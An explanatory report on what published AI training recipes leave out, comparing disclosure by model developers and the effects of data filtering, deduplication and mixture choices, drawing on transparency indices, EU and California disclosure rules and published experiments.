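# What published AI training recipes leave out, and whether it can be controlled

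## What is a training recipe, and what can be missing from a published one?

A large language model is a program that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that store what it has learned. A *training recipe* is the full set of choices about how to turn data and computing power into those weights: the data and its proportions, the network architecture, the settings of the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights), the training stages, the rewards and the order of the steps.

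Developers often publish a technical report on a model, and some also release an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, but neither provides the full recipe. The *unpublished part* is everything that affects the recipe's result but is missing from the public description, whether the developer keeps it secret, never wrote it down or owns it as an asset. Its size matters to governments that want to limit who can build the most powerful systems, because any restriction is weaker if anyone can rebuild those systems from public methods.

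### From raw text to a finished model

The stages are easiest to follow in a project that published nearly all of them. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents six models, the largest with about 375 billion weights. The team released the data, code, training logs and 380 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved part-way through training.

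Developers first collect web pages, program code, mathematics and scientific papers, discard poor or duplicated text, and remove text that overlaps with the tests they will later use. Then they set the data mixture, which is the proportion of each kind of text. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how a Korean model's developers cut a pool of 20 trillion tokens to a mixture of 10 trillion, judging text by quality and rarity. The K2 Team chose its mixture by predicting how each candidate would score at full scale, rather than simply taking the winner of its small experiments. Papers tend to report the size of the corpus and little about its make-up. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked the documentation of 41 model entries against 24 criteria. They credited 37 with stating the amount of data and three with giving its composition by domain, though a partial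 breakdown could score zero because the criteria were all-or-nothing.

Pretraining comes next and uses most of the computing power. The model reads sequence after sequence and predicts each next token, and the optimiser adjusts the weights to reduce the error, or loss. The developers choose the learning rate (the size of each adjustment), the batch size (how much text the model reads between adjustments) and the length of the run. Testing these choices at full scale would take too much computing power, so they experiment on small models and extrapolate. The K2 Team found that the best learning rate η fell roughly with the square root of the number of active weights N (η ∝ N^(−1/2)), so a model with four times as many active weights needs about half the rate. The team first aimed for a batch size near that of DeepSeek-V3, an earlier Chinese model, at about 67 million tokens. Small models trained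 with half the scaled-down batch ended with a training loss 2.7% to 5.1% lower, and the team halved its target. On text held back from training, the gain was much smaller, and at one of the three model sizes the smaller batch did worse, so the team had to judge which result to rely on.

Reports usually name this stage and its purpose. All 41 entries in the audit by Islam and Zaman described the model's stages and 37 described the training objectives, but only two fully reported the computing power used for the final run.

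Mid-training continues the same next-token prediction on more carefully selected text and in longer pieces. The largest K2 model read about 1.9 trillion tokens in this stage, while its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, grew from about 8,000 tokens to over 500,000. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, a paper from the chip company NVIDIA, Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026) complain that reports describe mid-training at a high level and rarely explain how developers built, filtered and weighted its data. Their own blend is 41% code changes with the surrounding discussion, 20% whole software repositories, 20% repeated pretraining text and 10% agentic traces (recordings of a model working through a task with tools). The rest comes from smaller sources.

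The model can now continue a text but is not yet much use as an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it on demonstrations of good answers. They choose whose demonstrations to use, which tasks to cover and how many examples to include. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks in an RL environment, a simulated setting with tools and a scoring rule. A verifier, either a program or another model, determines whether each attempt earns reward, and training makes rewarded behaviour more likely. The developers choose the tasks, the verifier and the learning algorithm.

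Developers also choose the order of these two stages. The K2 Team trained five specialist copies of its largest model by reinforcement learning, merged their weights into one model, and then did a final round of supervised fine-tuning. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes giving each specialist supervised fine-tuning first and reinforcement learning second, then training a single model to imitate the specialists. The paper's summary names the learning algorithm and mentions reward models fitted to each domain. Published recipes usually give about this much detail, but repeating the work would also require the tasks, the criteria and the scoring code.

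The stages depend on one another more than a report's chapters suggest. In *The Five Camps of Language Model Development*, the machine-learning researcher Colin Raffel (2025) thinks that semi-isolated teams build many of the leading models, with one team working on the architecture, another on the pretraining data, and so on. He doubts that the work really divides this way, and asks, for instance, how to filter pretraining data to suit the behaviour that later stages should bring out. If he is right, a good account of one stage can still mislead a reader who knows nothing about the others.

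### Four kinds of omission

Developers leave out some facts that they could write down. For example, GLM-5's developers reported mid-training the Chinese open-weight model on about 1.55 trillion tokens, 160 billion of them built from some ten million pairs of software problems and proposed code changes. According to Singhal and colleagues, the developers gave no details of the recipe. The missing proportions would take up little room, since NVIDIA's equivalent is a table of seven rows.

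Tacit knowledge is skill that people have and use but cannot fully write down, and that they normally learn by practice or contact. An example comes from the largest K2 run, where the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18 near step 199,555. Training resumed from a checkpoint 55 steps back, but the jump kept recurring at almost the same place until engineers went back to step 196,000. Soon afterward, the software restarted over forty times from step 200,500, and training got past the problem only after going back to step 200,000. The first problem required going back about 3,500 steps and the second 500. The system in *K2-Horizon* flags such cases for an engineer, who decides how far to go back. The team published what its engineers did, but someone could read that account and still not know what to do the next time.

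A published recipe can also lack assets, which are things a developer owns that a description can't supply. NVIDIA's release of *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) lists a collection of RL environments and fine-tuning datasets separately from the model's weights. The Solar Open 2 report describes practice scenarios that the model's developers built for conversation with tools, coding and office work, but it doesn't include the scenarios themselves.

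Working infrastructure is the software and machinery that keeps thousands of processors running one job and recovers when some of them fail. The K2 Team's training framework, xLLM, splits a model across groups of eight processors. A separate monitor checks the loss every half hour and returns the run to a checkpoint if ten consecutive steps all exceed 0.97 and the highest exceeds 1.2. Those thresholds fit the loss range of one run, and the team warns that they need retuning if the range shifts, so even a group that downloads the code has work to do before relying on it.

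A few developers try to close most of these gaps. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) and the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) both released training code and checkpoints from successive stages. *Apertus 1.5* also made all its training datasets available for download, and the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* published its data mixtures. Releases like these address missing facts, assets and software, but they can do less about missing tacit knowledge.

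The four kinds spread in different ways. Someone can leak a withheld fact in one sentence. Tacit knowledge spreads mostly when the people who have it move or teach others. Anyone who wants an asset must copy, buy or rebuild it, and the K2 training data alone is 21.6 terabytes. Infrastructure is partly code, which is easy to copy, and partly a cluster of machines with people who can run it.

The NVIDIA experiments illustrate the difference between a fact and an asset. It is now a public fact that agentic traces should make up about a tenth of the mid-training blend, while the asset is the traces themselves, over a million recordings totaling about 39 billion tokens. Singhal and colleagues trained one model on the full blend and another on the same blend without traces, then fine-tuned both, and the original model, in the same way. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, the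 original scored 59.7%, the model trained without traces 60.5%, and the model trained with them 63.5%. On a noisier test of command-line work, the model trained without traces did worse than the original. A competitor who learned the proportion but had no traces would have gained fairly little.

### What counts as an algorithmic insight

Security researchers use the term "algorithmic insight" for some of the knowledge in a training recipe. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the American research organisation RAND, defines it as a new technique, method or piece of design know-how that makes an AI system materially better, for example in efficiency, performance or ease of deployment. The term covers both the idea and its practical implementation, at any stage from pretraining to running the finished model.

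The definition of algorithmic insights excludes computing power, raw datasets and model weights. It also excludes public knowledge of machine learning, unless a company has packaged that knowledge in a proprietary implementation. For example, a new method of cleaning web text counts as an insight, but the text itself does not. Of the four kinds of omission, the definition covers withheld facts about method, tacit knowledge and the design of infrastructure, but not datasets, however expensive, or the machines. RL environments are a borderline case because they combine clever design with a stockpile of tasks. A policy that protected only algorithmic insights would miss much of what a published recipe lacks.

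The RAND team describes an insight by six properties, four of which affect how hard it is to protect. Size can range from a few sentences, for a new prompt format, to tens of thousands of lines of code, for a complete training pipeline. Access is the number of people who need the insight to do their jobs. Medium is where the insight is kept, whether in source code, a slideshow or someone's head. The same recipe may be kept in all of these at once, and each is open to a different sort of theft. Observability is how much an outsider can infer from the system's behaviour. An outsider may learn something about a model's architecture from how fast it answers, but a subtle training trick can leave no trace in its behaviour.

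The other two properties affect what an insight is worth to whoever takes it. Transferability is how readily it works on other models, hardware and tasks. Shelf life is how long it stays valuable before better methods overtake it or somebody else discovers it independently.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong correlation between an insight's strategic value and how easy it is to protect. Participants in their workshop thought that an idea as important as the transformer's attention mechanism, on which nearly all current language models rely, could leak through an overheard phone call. But a stolen recipe is useful only to someone who has the computing power, data and engineers to carry it out, or who can sell it to someone who does.

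### What makes an input controllable

A *control point* is an input to AI development that a firm or government can withhold or regulate to limit who can build a given capability. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case for choosing one input over the rest. It argues that rules on the use of finished models cannot suffice against the gravest risks, since a copy of a model runs on modest hardware and theft or public release can spread copies anywhere. Regulators therefore also need some control over development, and the paper argues that computing power, or compute, is the best input to control because of four properties.

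Compute is detectable: training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips in large buildings that draw a great deal of electricity. It is excludable, because whoever possesses a chip can stop others from using it. It is quantifiable, since inspectors can count chips and measure their performance. And its supply is concentrated, with one company, TSMC, making most of the advanced chips on machines that only one other company, ASML, produces. The ratings that Sastry and colleagues gave to each input, and to the trained model that comes out, are qualitative judgements:

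| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

Methods still matter when chips are controlled. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, for language models from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A fixed limit on chips therefore allows a more capable model each year, at least for developers who have the newer methods.

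The low excludability score for algorithms depends heavily on their being published. Once somebody has downloaded a paper, others can copy it at almost no cost, and the American government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that developers can keep data and algorithms private before publication, though theft remains a risk, and they expected leading companies to share less about their algorithms. But their table uses the same column for methods that anyone can download and methods that only a few people in one company know.

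## What do developers disclose about training, and what do they withhold?

Researchers at Stanford and other universities have measured disclosure since 2023 with the Foundation Model Transparency Index. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about one flagship model each. A company earns a point for each question it has publicly answered in enough detail. Thirty-four questions cover the data, computing power, methods and cost that go into a model, and the other 66 cover the finished model and its use. Two researchers scored each answer separately and agreed on 89% of them. The companies could then dispute the results.

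The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025, but this overstates the change in companies' behaviour. Only nine of the questions stayed the same, 55 were new, and Wan and colleagues made several of the others stricter. The group of companies also changed. DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney joined with scores of 32, 26, 14 and 14, while the nine returning companies averaged about 49. Some of the decline does reflect less disclosure. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published the computing power and energy used for its model in 2024 but not in 2025. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary from Stanford CRFM, the university centre behind the project.

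The companies scored lowest on the inputs to training. On average, they earned 31% of the points for explaining how they acquired their data, 26% for computing power, and 15% for the data's size, composition and availability. Eight of the 13 earned no points for data size, composition and availability. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most three of the 34 points for inputs, and Mistral and Midjourney earned none. Only IBM and Writer, which both sell mainly to businesses, stated how much computing power their final training run took. The developers whose models probably used the most computing power disclosed the least about it.

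IBM earned all 34 points. It estimated that its Granite 3 8B model cost $10 million: $4 million for processing data, $2 million for searching for good settings, $2 million for the final pretraining run and $2 million for the later stages. The final pretraining run, which produced the base model, therefore accounted for a fifth of the cost. Few developers publish enough for an outsider to calculate this share.

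A developer can score high on the Index without publishing a usable recipe. The Index covers only the five largest sources of each kind of data, and none of its questions deals directly with learning rates, failed experiments or the design of rewards. Readers have to look for those in the developers' own reports.

### Five reports compared

OpenAI became more secretive about training with its *GPT-4 Technical Report* of March 2023. In 2020 the company had published GPT-3's size, named the datasets used to train it and given the share of each in training. For GPT-4 it withheld the model's size, architecture, hardware, computing power, dataset construction and training method, citing competition and safety.

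DeepSeek disclosed much more in its January 2025 paper on R1, an open-weight model that reasons at length before it answers. The company described its learning algorithm, its rules for rewarding correct answers, and two approaches that had failed, but it did not release the problems it used for training. *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version that September, which added training settings and costs, but other groups have still found the results hard to reproduce.

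Microsoft's report of June 2026 is unusually full. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* runs to more than a hundred pages on a model with about a trillion weights, which read 30 trillion tokens in pretraining on some 8,000 processors and another 3.55 trillion in mid-training. It also explains how the team decided whether a change to the design was worth keeping. The team trained a series of models of increasing size on the existing design and fitted a curve to their results:

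L = A·C^(−α) + E

Here L is the loss, C is the training compute, and A, α and E are fitted constants. The team then trained models with the change and used the curve to calculate how much compute the old design would have needed to reach the same loss. Dividing that figure by the compute the new design actually used gives the *efficiency gain*, which is above 1 when the new design needs less compute.

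One of these tests concerned where to put the model's "experts", which are blocks of the network. Each token uses only a few of them. Microsoft's design alternates layers of experts with ordinary layers. A version with experts in every layer had an efficiency gain of 0.94 measured by arithmetic operations, but only 0.73 measured by training time. Adding a shared expert, which every token uses, raised the figures to 1.03 and 0.82. A competitor who saw only the final architecture would not know that Microsoft had tried the alternative, or that it lost on speed rather than on how well it learned, and might well pay to run the same experiment again.

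The report is similarly detailed about data. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *68 posts tagged “training-data”*, quotes an appendix in which Microsoft describes crawling about 1.2 trillion web pages and cutting them to 794 billion with a published block list and other filters. Microsoft also used its own detector of AI-written text to find and remove whole websites. But the crawl and the detector are proprietary, so readers don't have what they need to repeat the process.

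Thinking Machines Lab, the company of OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, released its first model, the open-weight Inkling, in July 2026 but published little about its training data. The *Inkling Model Card* (2026) gives the architecture down to the number of experts but has only three short paragraphs on training data, with nothing on proportions, learning rates or rewards. The company's *Training Data Documentation* has nine brief headings, names no dataset and describes general practice rather than any one model. Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher, notes that at launch the company also reported 45 trillion pretraining tokens, the two optimisers it used and more than 30 million attempts at tasks during reinforcement learning.

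The table sets these four beside the nearly complete *K2-Horizon* release. Hyperparameters are settings such as the learning rate and batch size.

| Model | Data sources | Mixture weights | Filters | Hyperparameters | Failed attempts | Rewards and environments | Infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Public and licensed data, unnamed | None | One, for sexual content | None | None | Human feedback; outline of a safety reward | None |
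| DeepSeek-R1 | Kinds and amounts | Partial, for fine-tuning | Outline | Main settings, in *Nature* | Two approaches | Rules described, problems withheld | Hardware and outline |
| MAI-Thinking-1 | Kinds, with page counts for the crawl | Method of choosing them | Steps described, detector withheld | Architecture in full; section on settings | Rejected designs, with measurements | Long description | Processors, software and cluster |
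| Inkling | Categories; one dataset named | None | General remarks | Optimisers and token count | None | Number of attempts | Maker of the hardware |
| K2-Horizon | Data released | Published | Described | Published, with logs | Unstable runs and a revised batch size | Order of training described | Code and recovery rules |

Whether a developer releases a model's weights is a poor guide to what else it discloses about training. Inkling's weights are free to download, while Microsoft offered MAI-Thinking-1 only to selected partners at launch. Yet Microsoft's report would be far more useful to someone building a model than what has been published about Inkling.

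### Why developers withhold

OpenAI named competition as a reason for withholding details in 2023, and the pattern of scores in the Index is consistent with that. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses earned about five times as many points for inputs as the rest. They have a commercial reason to be open, because business customers take on some of a model's risks and may want to know where its data came from. Wan and colleagues suggest, based on the scores rather than anything the companies told them, that companies with very large investments in computing see them as an advantage to protect. They also point out that common pressures can't explain why IBM answered everything and Mistral nothing, and conclude that much depends on each company's choice. But IBM probably gave up little by being open, because a leading developer has less to learn from a model with a $2 million pretraining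 run than IBM would have to learn from the leader.

Copyright gives developers an obvious reason to say little about their data. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors at least $1.5 billion to settle a case over some 500,000 pirated books. Willison notes that this comes to about $3,000 a book, when the maximum penalty was $150,000 a book. The evidence that such cases drive nondisclosure is circumstantial. Fear of a lawsuit could well lead a developer to leave a list of books out of a report, but it is a weaker explanation for why eight of the 13 companies did not state even the quantity of their data. It is also a weaker explanation for why only IBM disclosed which sources it had licensed, since a licence is a defence against a copyright claim.

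Detailed disclosure also exposes developers to criticism. Microsoft announced that it had trained MAI-Thinking-1 on "clean and commercially licensed data", and Willison at first wondered whether the company had done so without an unlicensed copy of the web. After reading the appendix about the crawl, he wrote that the model had the same licensing problems as its rivals. If Microsoft's documentation had been as short as Inkling's, he would have had much less information to judge by.

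Safety is harder to assess as a motive, because a company worried about misuse would hide the same methods as one worried about rivals. Anthropic and Google both cite security when they decline to answer some of the Index's questions, yet both disclosed how they protect their weights from theft, which one would expect to be a sensitive subject. This suggests that they can publish at least some sensitive material at an acceptable risk, but it doesn't show whether the same is true of training methods.

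Avoiding the effort of writing things up is the most mundane of the four motives, and the evidence for it is fairly good. One company declined to take part in the 2025 Index because its team was too busy. When the researchers sent companies their provisional scores, the companies clarified or added enough to gain almost ten points on average, and AI21 Labs gained 19. In 2024, after the researchers asked companies for reports, each company made new information public on an average of 16.6 questions. So companies will disclose some of what is missing from public documents if someone asks. This applies more to facts that somebody in the company can look up than to tacit knowledge.

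### What the law forces out

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the summary is meant to make training data more transparent and to help people with legitimate interests, such as copyright holders. The duty took effect in August 2025, as set out in the Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*, and enforcement began a year later.

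The template's size ranges are coarse. For text, a provider ticks one of three boxes: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. The top of the middle range is ten thousand times the bottom. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, a critique from a European digital-policy group, argues that such ranges weaken the duty to disclose, and says that three major providers had released new models without meeting even this standard.

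Inkling's filing shows how little a provider may disclose. In its *Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI Model* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab selected the top size range for text and named one public dataset, Common Crawl, a large free archive of web pages. When asked for the most relevant domain names it had crawled, the company listed categories such as academic, mathematical and code-related content, and it did not name its crawler.

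The template also asks which models on the market generated any synthetic data. Thinking Machines Lab answered that it had used "internal models and third party models". Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported on the day of the release that the final training phase had used data from Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. The launch coverage was more informative than the legal filing on both this point and the number of tokens.

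*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) presents a method for grading these summaries, and the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin uses it. The lab's *Inkling* (2026) gives the filing a C+ for transparency and a C+ for usefulness. The section on crawled data has the lowest usefulness score, about 40%. The lab's *GPT-5.5* gives OpenAI's summary a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. The grades measure how well a summary serves the public and rights holders, so even an A would not mean that an engineer could rebuild the dataset.

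Compliance has been patchy. A few days after enforcement began, the AI Accountability Lab had found 39 public summaries and believed another 20 were missing (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). Most of the summaries it graded earned about a C for transparency and between a C− and a D for usefulness. The count on the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* is now 80. The EU's AI Office is investigating whether providers have complied and can fine those that have not.

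California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to provide a high-level summary of their datasets. QuillBot's *AI Models and Training Data*, a statement by a maker of writing software, cites the state's civil code and answers questions about the kinds of data, its quantity, how the company acquired it, and whether it includes personal or copyrighted material. The answers can be very general. On copyright, QuillBot's *Does your training data include any data protected by copyright* says only that the company's public datasets "may include some protected text". A similar document, Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement*, puts the company's data at 4 to 5 petabytes, with thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples per dataset. Thinking Machines Lab's disclosure has nine headings, which cover much the same subjects as the California law,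 and gives the quantity of data as "trillions of tokens".

Both laws cover where data came from and, more briefly, how the developer cleaned it. Neither requires a developer to publish its mixture weights, learning rates, failed runs, reward design or infrastructure, so a company could answer every question precisely and still keep most of its recipe private.

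## How much depends on choosing and filtering the data?

Developers describe data less than any other part of training, although its effect is fairly easy to measure by training the same model in the same way on two datasets and comparing the scores. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) ran 416 such experiments. They collected 240 trillion tokens of raw web text from Common Crawl, fixed the architecture and training settings at each of five scales, and changed only the text. Their main score averages 22 tests, on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect.

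| Choice | Model and training text | Worst option tried | Best option tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool for extracting text from web pages | 1.4 billion weights, 29 billion tokens | 20.7 | 24.5 |
| Kind of quality filter | 1.4 billion weights, 29 billion tokens | 26.1 | 30.2 |
| Examples of good text used to train the filter | 6.9 billion weights, 138 billion tokens | 34.7 | 41.0 |
| Share of pages kept | 6.9 billion weights, 138 billion tokens | 38.7 | 41.0 |

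For comparison, giving the larger model twice as much text from the team's best dataset raised its score from 44.1 to 48.9. So the choice of examples for a filter, which a technical report can easily leave out, made a bigger difference than doubling the length of training. Li and colleagues lacked the computing power to study how much scores vary between identical runs, so gaps of a fraction of a point may be chance, but most gaps in the table are several points.

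### From a web crawl to a training set

The Allen Institute for AI releases its models with all their data, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the number of documents left after most steps. The team started with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl.

A crawl stores each page as HTML code, in which menus, adverts and footers surround the text, so developers need a tool to extract it. Common Crawl supplies its own plain-text version, which several early public datasets used, but it came last in the comparison by Li and colleagues. Mathematics and program code are especially easy to lose during extraction. Microsoft AI wrote custom extractors for some websites, and trained on Wikipedia's raw markup because it gave better results than cleaned text, even though it was about three times as long. A paper may name its main extraction tool but will rarely list the sites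 that needed special treatment.

The Olmo team then applied simple rules, discarding pages that were too short or too long, had too many symbols, repeated themselves, contained common spam phrases or were not in English. This left 38.8 billion pages. The cut-offs matter as much as the rules. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) tested such choices at the AI company Hugging Face by training models of 1.71 billion weights that differed only in their data, with two runs for each version. One old rule, which drops every line that doesn't end in punctuation, gave the largest gain of any single rule but deleted about 30% of the text. The other rules in its set, applied together, did better and deleted only about 7%. The Hugging Face team considered more than fifty filters and kept a handful.

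Developers then remove duplicates. The usual method, MinHash, finds pages that are nearly the same. Penedo and colleagues broke each page into overlapping five-word sequences, computed 112 short fingerprints from them, and divided the fingerprints into 14 groups of eight. Two pages count as duplicates if all eight fingerprints match in any group. For pages that share a fraction s of their sequences, the probability of this is

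1 − (1 − s^8)^14

which comes to about 77% when s is 0.75.

Removing duplicates from all 96 crawls together left 4 trillion tokens and barely improved the model, though the team had expected it to help. It removed up to 90% of the text in the oldest crawls, because later crawls contained copies of it. The team trained one model on the text kept from a 2013 crawl and another on the text deleted from it, and the deleted text produced the better model. The kept text had more adverts and lists of keywords. Removing duplicates within each crawl separately left 20 trillion tokens and produced a much stronger model.

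Ettinger and colleagues removed duplicates across all their crawls, which cut 38.7 billion pages to 9.7 billion, and their models are good. They compensated later by repeating the best pages, so whether to remove duplicates across all crawls or only within each one depends on what the developer plans to do afterward. A report that mentions only "deduplication" could mean either.

The last filter is usually a quality classifier, a small program trained to tell good pages from ordinary ones. Li and colleagues trained theirs on about 400,000 documents, half of them good examples and half random web pages. They got their best results when the good examples were model-written answers to instructions and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. The score fell from 41.0 to 35.7 when they used Wikipedia instead, though it seems a natural choice. Human ratings of quality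 were of limited use, and keeping the pages that other pages were most likely to link to gave worse results than using no quality filter. Because these results are hard to guess, it is valuable to know which examples worked.

The threshold for keeping a page matters too. For FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational web pages, Penedo and colleagues used Meta's Llama 3 70B model to grade sample pages, then trained a classifier on the grades. According to *GneissWeb* (2025), a paper on a later web dataset, keeping pages that score 3 or more leaves 1.3 trillion tokens, while a threshold of 2 leaves 5.4 trillion, and either set could be described as "filtered for educational value".

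Li and colleagues trained models of the same size on FineWeb-Edu and on their own filtered dataset, DCLM-Baseline, both drawn from Common Crawl. After about 280 billion tokens, the FineWeb-Edu model scored 37.3% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, and the DCLM-Baseline model scored 50.8%. *OLMoE* (2024) points out that Li and colleagues built DCLM-Baseline through experiments that targeted MMLU among other tests, so the comparison favours their dataset. Leaked test questions don't seem to explain the result, because the score didn't fall when they removed the overlaps they could find and trained again.

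### Rewritten text and the final stages

Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages into cleaner explanations, worked solutions or questions and answers. Repeating this requires the prompt, the rewriting model and the original pages. Ettinger and colleagues wanted to use two rewritten datasets whose licences were too restrictive, so they made their own versions from the published descriptions, which gave them an unusual chance to see how well such descriptions can be followed. For the mathematics, they applied the published method to similar source text with a different model, Qwen3, and for the code they followed the published two-stage procedure.

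The team tested each dataset by continuing the training of a partly trained model for a few billion tokens, usually half from that dataset and half from the web. The original mathematics dataset raised scores on two tests by 16.0 and 24.5 points, and the copy raised them by 18.5 and 27.4, though the copy was also larger. For code, the original added 10.3 points and the copy only 5.0, but the copy added 13.5 when the team used two and a half times as much of it. A good description was therefore enough to rebuild the mathematics dataset fully, while the rebuilt code dataset needed more text to match the original.

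Most candidate data sources failed. For mathematics, the Olmo team used 80 of these short tests to evaluate 25 sources and kept five. It also tested NVIDIA's collection of model-written text and found that only one of the five kinds was worth using, since the others did worse than natural web pages. Few papers report negative results like these.

Developers save much of their best text for mid-training. A small collection has little effect when the model reads it among trillions of other tokens, but it can have a large effect near the end. Microsoft AI raised the share of science, technology and mathematics to 35% at this stage and kept code at 55%. To find sources that the model had begun to memorise, it measured how much of the improvement on each source came from tokens the model already predicted with near-certainty. It then allowed fewer further repeats of the sources it identified.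 *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that the Allen Institute used its mathematics text twice in a 100-billion-token version of this stage and four times in a 300-billion-token version, to keep the proportions roughly constant.

### Predicting a good mixture from small models

A developer with a clean collection still has to decide how much of each kind of text to use. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Laws*, propose a formula that small models can supply the numbers for:

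L_i(r) = c_i + k_i exp(Σ_j t_ij r_j)

L_i is the model's loss on text from domain i, such as program code. r_j is the share of the training text that comes from domain j, and the shares add up to 1. The constant c_i is the part of the loss that no change of mixture can remove, k_i sets the size of the rest, and t_ij measures how training on domain j affects performance on domain i. A negative t_ij means text from j helps. For instance, if t_ij is −2, moving ten percentage points of the mixture to j from a domain that has no effect on i multiplies the removable part of the loss by e^(−0.2), a reduction of about 18%.

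Ye and colleagues trained models on 32 mixtures of code, books and web pages. They fitted a formula to the results from 24 of these and used it to predict the losses for the other eight. On code, the predictions were off by about 0.04 on average, while guessing the midpoint of the observed range would have been off by 0.88.

These constants apply only to one model size and one length of training. To choose a mixture for a larger model, the team trained small models on each sample mixture. It fitted one curve to how the loss falls with longer training and another to how it falls with larger models, then extrapolated both. It then fitted the mixing formula to the extrapolated losses and picked the mixture with the lowest predicted loss. A model with a billion weights, trained on 100 billion tokens of that mixture, did about as well as one trained for 48% more steps on the default mixture.

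In *Olmix*, Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) developed the version used for Olmo 3. They train many models with 30 million weights, each on a different mixture, and fit a separate formula for each test. With 64 domains, a billion-weight model trained on their best mixture did about 12% better than one trained on each source in proportion to its size, and matched that model's final performance in a third of the training steps. Every mixture involves trade-offs. In a test on web topics alone, Ettinger and colleagues report that the chosen mixture improved the average but made 13 of 54 tasks slightly worse.

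Even published mixing methods leave out details. Chen and colleagues list seven decisions that anyone using such a method must make, and found that earlier papers rarely explained how many small models to train or how to spread them over the possible mixtures. The paper on one earlier method, RegMix, recommended test models with a million weights. Chen and colleagues found that models this small were unreliable guides, because their results had a correlation of 0.73 with those of billion-weight models, compared with about 0.9 for models of 15 million weights or more. They then found in RegMix's public code that its "1M" models actually had closer to 15 million weights. The method worked, but someone who followed the paper without checking the code would have used models that were too small.

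### A mixture that won the small test and lost the large one

Microsoft AI used a similar approach to choose the data for MAI-Thinking-1. The search involved several thousand models with between 760 million and 4 billion active weights (those a model uses for any one token). The report illustrates the search with 183 models, one for each of 61 data mixtures at each of three model sizes.

In the most informative experiment, the team trained an earlier generation of the model on two mixtures, one about half code and the other with much more science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) text, and kept everything else the same. With 5 billion active weights, the STEM-heavy mixture did better on STEM text held back from training, as one would expect. With 23 billion active weights and about 20 trillion tokens, it led early in training, but the code-heavy mixture overtook it about halfway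 through and finished with the better STEM score.

This contradicts the common assumption that the ranking of mixtures stays much the same as models grow. RegMix depends on that assumption, according to the survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026). Microsoft attributes the reversal to two sources of good STEM text that had many near-duplicates and little variety. They made up 11.8% of the STEM-heavy mixture and 0.3% of the other. The team hypothesizes that these sources helped a small model more than a large one, but doesn't report a run that removed only those two sources.

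A short test can miss the problem. Suppose a source contains 50 billion tokens and makes up 10% of the mixture. A test of 100 billion tokens takes 10 billion from it, a fifth of the source, so no page needs to be repeated. A full run of 30 trillion tokens takes 3 trillion, so the model trains on the whole source 60 times. Near-duplicates add to the repetition, because much the same text recurs even within the first pass.

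Chen and colleagues deal with exact repetition by limiting each source's share:

r_j ≤ k N_j / R

N_j is the number of tokens in the source, R is the length of the full run, and k is the most times the model may read the source. Microsoft set k at 8, which would limit the 50-billion-token source to 1.3% of a 30-trillion-token run. In the short test, the same formula imposes no limit. None of the six earlier methods that Chen and colleagues compared had such a rule. Earlier research suggests that up to four readings do little harm, but there is no agreed value for k, and the choice considerably affects which mixture is best. In their experiments, a looser limit gave more of the mixture to software development and less to literature.

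Repetition may not be the whole explanation. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, a theoretical paper from 2026, argues that domains compete for a model's limited capacity, so the best mixture could change with model size even if no text were repeated. The formula in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (Shukor, Bethune and colleagues, 2025) includes both model size and the amount of training text. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) corrects for size in another way, and its method did well on models of up to 55 billion weights. But only 1.2 billion of the largest model's weights were active, far fewer than in the Microsoft run where the ranking reversed.

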